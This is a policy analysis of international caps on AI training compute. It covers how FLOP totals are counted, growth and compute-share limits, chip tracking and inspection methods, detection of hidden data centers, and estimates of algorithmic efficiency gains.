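A ceiling means little until the law defines what to add up. Developers build models in stages, reuse old ones and train on text that other models wrote, so one model can have several plausible totals. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP:

| How the developer makes the model | Latest step only (FLOP) | Everything behind the model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three training stages of 4 × 10^23 each | 4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
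| 10^23 of extra training on an old model that took 5 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Merging two versions of a 7 × 10^23 model, each with 2 × 10^23 of extra training | Almost nothing | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 8 × 10^23 of training on text from a model that took 5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 |

Merging combines the parameters of two models, for instance by averaging them, which takes hardly any computation. The last total in the table includes 2 × 10^23 FLOP for generating the text, enough for a 100-billion-parameter model to produce a trillion tokens.

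Aguirre proposes counting every computation that could have affected a model's output, from data preparation to the training of any other model that supplied text, which would make all four models illegal. If only the latest step counted, all four would be legal, and any developer could evade the cap by dividing its work into pieces.

Aguirre's rule is hard to apply to text from the web, because chatbots wrote some of it. Taken literally, the rule could add the training compute of GPT-6 Astra to that of a small model trained on a few of its answers. Aguirre therefore stops the count wherever a person has significantly changed the material, which leaves inspectors to decide how much editing is significant. The European rule is easier to apply, because it counts the computation used to generate the text but not the training of the model that generated it. In the table's last case, the European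 rule would put the developer exactly at the ceiling.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats old models differently, counting any new training of a model from before the agreement as post-training. The developer can therefore use up to 10^23 FLOP of new compute, however much the original model took. This avoids disputes about the training history of models whose records may be poor or secret. However, neither the definition of a training run nor the article on training specifies how to treat a series of runs on the same model. A developer might train one model in 100 rounds of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, each just below the level that requires approval, and use almost 10^24 FLOP in total without telling anyone. Inspectors would surely treat that as a single run, but the treaty should state the rule explicitly.

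Failed experiments raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. Aguirre would not count the nine rejected models, so the one the developer kept would be legal. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best training settings, so an inspector could treat the ten as one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Leaving out failures makes the total for a finished model easier to state, but it lets a rich company pay for more attempts than a poor one and so keep part of the advantage that the cap is supposed to remove.

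What counts towards a cap also depends on how a FLOP is defined. Miotti defines it as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. A literal reading would exempt most of the work on a modern model. Under MIRI's draft, the total is either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

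### Limits on yearly growth

A cap could also rise on a schedule. OpenAI suggested in February 2023 that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, but it did not propose a rate.

Suppose the largest permitted run is 10^27 FLOP today. If the law let that cap at most double each year, developers would need three years and four months to reach 10^28 FLOP, instead of the 17 months it would take with fivefold growth a year. If the law allowed 50 percent growth a year, they would need five years and eight months.

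In the contest from the previous section, this delay only slightly reduces the motive to race. If training compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, the 10^28 model would arrive about 23 months later. At the same 10 percent yearly discount, a prize worth 100 would then be worth about 82, and each side would spend about 20 instead of 25. The delay may still be worth having for other reasons, such as time for safety research.

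The wording of a growth limit also determines whether trailing companies can catch up. If one company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^26, and each may only double its own largest run every year, the leader can stay ten times ahead for as long as the rule lasts. This would give companies a very strong incentive to be ahead when the rule begins. A common ceiling that starts at 10^27 and doubles every year would let the second company close the gap as fast as it could buy chips.

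### Limits on the share of compute for research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed limiting how a company uses its total compute, with no cap on any single training run. It suggested that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent directly on them. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and nearly all of its code, so a company that hid capability research there would pay for work that also benefited its rivals.

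The November version, set out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), centres on a cap on capabilities research. That category covers experimenting with algorithms and data, preparing data, training more capable models, and running AI inside the company for any of these purposes. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research cuts that share to 19 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

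Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 percent starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does most of the work of improving AI. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

Any such estimate depends on how fast compute grows and how much research depends on it. The group's model of AI progress, which it also used for the August proposal, treats the growth of compute as fixed. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post that adapts that model, puts this growth at about 180 percent a year, a factor of 2.8. At that rate, about 17 months after a cut from 64 to 15 percent, the company would have as much compute for capabilities research as before the cap, though far less than without one.

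A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a sense of the slowdown in the meantime. It makes the pace of software progress proportional to:

L^0.55 × R^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. If R falls to 15/64 of its former level and L stays the same, progress slows to about 52 percent of its former pace. The real slowdown could be greater, because the cap also covers the compute that runs AI researchers, so L would fall too.

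The forecast without a cap is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task is July 2027. ronbodkin gets June 2027 from similar assumptions, but February 2029 if AI is slower to learn which experimental gains will hold up in real use. The same cap might delay such AI by quite different amounts in these two cases, so the one-year figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

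Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, about whether capabilities research is the right place to take compute from. In Gan's baseline, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one further percentage point. Larsen and Dean, by contrast, send most of the freed compute to customers. However, Gan's regulator cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline or reduce customers' service by more than a set amount. The result is therefore little evidence about a long slowdown, which advocates of a hard cap want.

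An alternative is the AI Futures Project's rule that companies use only older models in AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the research cap as about equal to this rule or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the rule has more lasting benefits.

### Which designs shrink the prize

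A limit on growth or on the share of compute delays the largest rewards but does not remove them. Larsen and Dean accept this. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

A share limit can still reduce research effort by making research more expensive. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that wants one more unit of compute for capabilities research must run 5.7 more units for other purposes. If those other uses earn back only half their cost, the cost of a unit of research rises from 1 to about 3.8. In Tullock's contest, a side facing a cost of c per unit chooses V/4c units of effort, where V is the prize, so with a prize of 100, research falls from 25 units to about 6.5. This reduction disappears if customers pay the full cost of the extra chips, since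 the company can then expand its fleet for free. Because the prize is still 100, a company would also gain a good deal by passing off research as something else.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that if training runs are delayed but research isn't slowed, better methods would pile up unused, and the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime. Whoever had the best unused methods would have a head start on the next run, so research would remain part of the race. This criticism applies to a rising ceiling and to any fixed ceiling that developers expect to be lifted.

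A fixed or falling ceiling can remove part of the prize for winning the race, but how much depends on its level and exceptions. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 would prevent developers from building models beyond GPT-6 Astra. Companies further behind could still race for a tenfold or larger increase in compute, and all companies could still compete to find better methods at that scale. The limit on inference speed would remove some of the winner's remaining advantage, because it could not run its system at unlimited scale.

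Miotti's ban on possession is the strictest on the leading companies, which would have to withdraw nearly all their current products. It would leave the most valuable models to the multinational consortium. Unless states trusted the consortium's promise to share the benefits, the treaty might replace the race between companies with competition between states for influence over the consortium.

MIRI's draft removes the reward for training larger models but lets developers keep profiting from the models they already have. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, while a rival whose best model took a tenth of the compute could not legally train an equal. A company that expected the agreement would therefore want to finish the largest run it could before the start date. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years after its proposal. If training compute keeps growing fivefold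 a year, the largest exempt model would by then use 5 to 25 times as much training compute.

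## Enforcing a cap through chips and data centers

A cap weakens the motive to race only if each rival believes that the others are obeying it. Nobody can count floating-point operations from outside a building, but the chips that perform them are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories, so enforcement starts with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into bringing new chips under monitoring, finding existing chips, and making sure that monitored chips do no forbidden training. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) They compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to misuse of monitored chips, although they consider hidden chips the harder problem.

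### The companies behind the chips

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues estimate that most AI chips come from a type of production line that only two or three plants have. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that there are also few large users of chips.

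Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging and testing to a declared data center. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay in the inventory until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

These checks would show how many chips leave the factories and where each one goes first. They would not cover chips sold before monitoring began or show what any chip computes. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, finds that governments can already restrict sales of chipmaking machines and watch for new plants. Complete production controls still need some engineering, but no new science.

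Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly in the next few years. China's own emerging chip industry is a more immediate difficulty, because international inspectors could monitor it only with China's consent.

### A register of chips

MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to list every "covered chip cluster" and move it to a declared site. The list must give the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and countries must update it at least every 90 days. A cluster is covered if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or memory, and if they share a site, have fast connections or work together on one task.

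The limit of 16 is a compromise. A cluster ten times larger could reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six months at 40 percent of full speed. A much lower limit would start to affect hobbyists and create many more places to search. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be hard to enforce, but they say it might have to fall to eight.

Some owners would not declare everything, so inspectors would compare the register with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to a specific company, but that about a million would remain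 unaccounted for.

A million chips is only 5 percent of the total. But a million H100s working together at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share.

Inspectors also need to know that a listed chip stays where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that would work immediately but depends entirely on physical access. Inspectors would visit the site, count the chips and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

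A chip could also report its location. A trusted server sends it a random message, and the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

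The method proves a chip's location only as long as the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. A reply also does not show what the chip is computing. A chip that sends no reply could be broken, switched off or stolen.

### Smuggling and the chip-tracking bills

American export controls on China show how chips escape tracking. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes criminal cases that US prosecutors filed against eleven people between November 2025 and October 2026. Two of them have pleaded guilty. In each case, an American supplier sold the chips legally, and intermediaries later diverted them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $974 million would buy roughly 31,000 chips.

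The largest case is separate from these four. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's central figure. Such servers usually hold eight chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Running at 40 percent of full speed, the 130 servers could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

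Regulators can also lose track of chips through ordinary sales and leases. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). The US Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

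The American smuggling cases amount to about 110,000 chips at the H100 price, or half a percent of the world's stock. Nobody knows how much prosecutors have missed, though Ansari cites a view that diversion has been relatively small. Smuggling on this scale may be tolerable under export controls, which aim to keep a rival behind, but it would be far more serious under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could break in a month.

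The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require tracking of exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reveal whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be periodic, whereas surprise visits would give owners no time to prepare.

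In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act would track only the location of chips outside the United States, whereas enforcing a cap would require information on both the location and use of chips everywhere.

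### Checks at declared sites

Under MIRI's draft, large data centers could stay where they are and private companies could keep owning them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit and could more easily disable the chips if a country broke out of the agreement.

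Ansari's ratings suggest that the checks which work today provide only rough evidence of what chips are doing:

| Check | What inspectors observe | What it shows | Readiness in 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Chips, cables and seals | Declared chips are present | Usable now | What the chips compute |
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours and chip types for each customer | How much compute a customer bought | Usable now | Chips outside the cloud |
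| Power meters | Electricity use over time | How heavily a site is working | Usable now for rough estimates | The difference between training and other heavy computing |
| Workload classification | Patterns in power, memory and network use | Whether the work resembles AI training | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Training that an owner disguises |
| On-chip metering | A protected count of operations | The total FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research and development | Chips without a meter |
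| Recomputing samples | Saved stages of a training run | The declared run took place as described | Needs research and development | Undeclared runs |

Workload classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but no one has systematically tested them against owners who try to deceive them. On-chip metering is also at an early stage. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

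A meter could be secure enough even if a state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, because altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, so that inspectors can detect an attack afterwards. The more serious danger is that a state could introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacture that affects every chip.

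### Limiting the network

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, while a chatbot answering questions needs to send out only text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 review, considers replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes per second between server racks with connections that carry about 100 megabytes per second, or 4,000 times less. Inspectors could instead leave the cables in place and attach taps that measure the traffic.

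Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run today's models for customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think this is possible with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the owner's code. Ansari agrees that external limits could be available soon, but rates limits built into the chips as speculative. Neither kind prevents training within a group, so inspectors would still need to keep each group small.

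The review also considers checks that use up spare computing power or memory, which would leave less room for hidden work. It finds them probably practical, but nobody has yet demonstrated a robust version.

### Recomputing part of a run

To prove how it trained a model, a developer can save copies of the parameters at regular intervals and record the data it used between them. An inspector chooses some intervals at random, repeats the calculations from one saved copy and compares the result with the next. If a share f of the intervals contains false records, the chance that k random samples include at least one of them is:

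1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of a training run's intervals are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. An inspector can therefore check the run without repeating all of it.

To recompute the samples, the inspector needs the code, data and parameters, which a developer will not want to hand to a rival country. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the work in a data center that both sides trust, but acknowledge that one would be hard to create. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to collect the evidence and a closed system to recompute it and release only a report in an agreed format. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because repeated calculations and physical monitoring would expose errors. They would only have to trust some simple analogue parts, which both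 could inspect.

Recomputing a declared run does not prove that the chips did nothing else. To show that, inspectors would have to add up the time that the site's chips spent on verified work and check that too little remained for a forbidden run. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 needs about 690,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out a run of that size. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would take the whole site about eight years, so inspectors could tolerate much larger gaps.

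If the checks leave too much doubt, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch off the chips while inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort. It needs no new technology, but the owner loses all the income from those chips.

### Audited compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean propose a system that companies could adopt without an international agreement or a global register. Each company would log every task its chips performed, including the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the task. The company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate capabilities research from other work, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle.

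The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean want the disclosures to move as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel with penalties for false statements.

They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, since a company under pressure would have strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. The remaining risks include dishonest executives, compute missing from the company's own records, and mislabeled research.

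With a 6 percent error, audited disclosures are much better suited to limits on how companies divide their compute than to a hard cap on a single training run. If the error is a share of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent. Auditors would still notice if it used 60 percent. But 6 percent of a million H100s, running for a year at 40 percent of full speed, could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three-quarters of the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

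### Looking for undeclared sites

Hidden sites are easier to find when they are large, so a higher cap is easier to enforce. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time a site of each size would need at 40 percent of full speed:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months | High; difficult to conceal |
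| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Good, unless the owner conceals the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years | Very low |

A developer would need about 80,000 H100 chips to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, but only about 80 to exceed a cap of 10^24. This is a problem for advocates of a cap, because the low caps that remove most of the reward for racing are the hardest to enforce. Better algorithms will make the problem worse if regulators have to keep lowering the cap.

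Large data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

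Similarly, one satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they think observers could not rule out hidden centers with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if owners actively conceal their sites.

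Electricity records have a similar limit, because factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do, though most shops and offices don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the range is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about as much power. Investigators also need the local electricity company's cooperation, whereas they can use satellites without permission.

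Whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as the purpose of a training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and governments have long experience with both. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each employee has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a project with 100 employees has a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, while one with ten has a 10 percent chance.

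A tip or a suspicious image could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand access to a site that a country has not declared. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves these inspections, and its decisions require consensus. As written, the draft seems to let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory.

### Training across distant sites

Most ways of finding a large training run assume that it happens in one place. Newer training methods reduce the need for fast connections between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The INTELLECT-1 project, which used such a method, combined results only once every 38 minutes.

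Startups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below even the 10^24 cap. Ansari says it is still unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training. If they can, Ansari thinks large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

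Spreading a training run across several data centers would weaken satellite and power monitoring, because each site could be small. It would also weaken limits on network speed and leave inspectors with no single building to shut down. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, since a chip under continuous monitoring cannot secretly join a run elsewhere.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers several further responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as MIRI's draft already does with its 1,280-gigabyte ceiling. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or rely on intelligence agencies. A lower chip limit would mean more intrusive searches, and a skilled adversary might hide its traffic. MIRI's draft also restricts research into methods that would allow dangerous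 training outside monitored sites, but leading AI companies are still publishing such research.

### Penalties

Within one country, a government can prosecute a company that breaks the cap or order cloud providers to stop serving it. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules, though this has no effect on a developer with its own chips. Between countries, MIRI's draft starts with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these fail, members could take stronger action to disrupt the forbidden project.

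Chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed would be a less violent option. Engineers have designed such mechanisms on paper, but Ansari thinks they are years away from reliable use. Many countries would also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off. One proposed compromise would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable the chips.

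Penalties have to deter a secret training run or stop it early, because punishing the developer afterward may not remove the model. A frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and its owner can copy it like any other file. Barnett notes that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

### How long governments can still enforce a cap

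Governments can demand new security features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration will last until between 2032 and 2036. Developing and deploying the most important features would take five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study appeared, they would have finished between late 2031 and early 2034. If the concentration ended in 2032, only the fastest programmes would finish in time. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement without the new features, because inspectors with enough physical access could often do the same job.

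Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, gives no date by which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI and doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return in advance. Barnett lists 15 ways it could happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett considers another six difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training, and the other four reversible, such as a refusal by states to accept inspections.

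Some of Barnett's recommendations would be useful even without a cap. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Renting would keep the chips in large data centers, where inspectors could find them later.

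## How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding better methods and training data, so the best model that can be trained under a fixed cap improves from year to year. If it improves quickly, the cap only postpones the prize, and rivals who expect this have a reason to keep racing.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Despite the name, it covers better data as well as better algorithms. A method that reaches the same test results with a third of the compute triples it. Researchers combine the two quantities into one:

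effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

If training methods become ten times as efficient as they were in 2026, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. The resulting model should be about as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

Let g be the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Under a fixed cap of C, the largest legal run after t years has an effective compute of:

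C × g^t

To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to lower the cap after t years to:

C × g^(−t)

A fixed cap allows what once took 100 times as much compute when g^t reaches 100, which happens after log(100) / log(g) years. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the results depend heavily on g:

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until the cap allows what once took 10^26 FLOP | Years until it allows what once took 10^27 FLOP | Cap after two years that would hold effective compute constant (FLOP) |
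|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 10^22 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, so the third column shows roughly how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers from training an equally capable model. Lowering the cap to match 60-fold gains in algorithmic efficiency would soon make it unenforceable. Two such reductions would bring it down to 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in eight days at 40 percent of full speed.

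A fixed cap also removes much less of the incentive to race if developers expect these gains to let them build the blocked models under the cap. In the Tullock contest, a cap that put 80 of a prize of 100 out of reach cut each side's spending from 25 to 5. Suppose the missing 80 comes from models that would once have taken 10^26 FLOP. If g is 10, the 80 comes back within reach after two years. At a discount of 10 percent a year, it is worth about 65 today, so the whole prize is worth 85 and each side spends 21. If g is 3, each side spends 18.

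A regulator who lowers the cap on a schedule has to guess g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If the guess is too low, and the cap falls threefold a year while g is 10, the effective compute allowed under the cap still grows 3.3-fold a year and rises a hundredfold in under four years. If the guess is too high, and the cap falls tenfold a year while g is only 3, the best model a developer may train gets worse every year.

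### Estimating the yearly gain

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they infer it from the training compute, test results and release dates of released models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt, looked at image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that this figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work that first makes a new capability possible.

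*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for language models. It covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fits a statistical model in which prediction error depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the date. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so g was close to 3. This is the source of the threefold yearly drop that Scher and colleagues cite.

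An updated 95 percent range for the same estimate is 1.5 to 64. The study also covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers at a given date are equally efficient, which they are not. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, has argued that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times too fast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around another problem, which is that models soon score near 100 percent on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that:

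capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how strongly capability responds to compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly gain is a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6.

Measuring k required models of different sizes that shared the same training methods. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The Llama 2 family implies a yearly gain of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a gain of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When k is low, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the estimated gain from algorithms is larger.

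In the same study, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in training compute. On that rough estimate, a cap that froze training compute would have slowed progress by a little under half.

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. The median of these lines implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implies nearly 60-fold.

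The individual lines show gains ranging from 2 to 30,000, and the steepest covers only seven months. One critic suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also do better because developers train them for these tests or let them reason for longer before answering. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

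Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, shows how badly such lines can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. If that ratio recurred every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million. Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, now estimates g at about 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The essay describes the evidence as shoddy and the figure as a best guess.

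A larger dataset helps explain the disagreement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates improvements that all developers shared from those specific to one company or one model. Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5 a year.

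But when Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest model to reach a fixed, fairly low score, they found that the compute needed had fallen 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Methods that track record holders, such as Scher's, will therefore give much higher estimates of the gain than methods that track the average.

| Source | What it measures | Central yearly gain | Range |
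|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability across 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher | Least compute yet used to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

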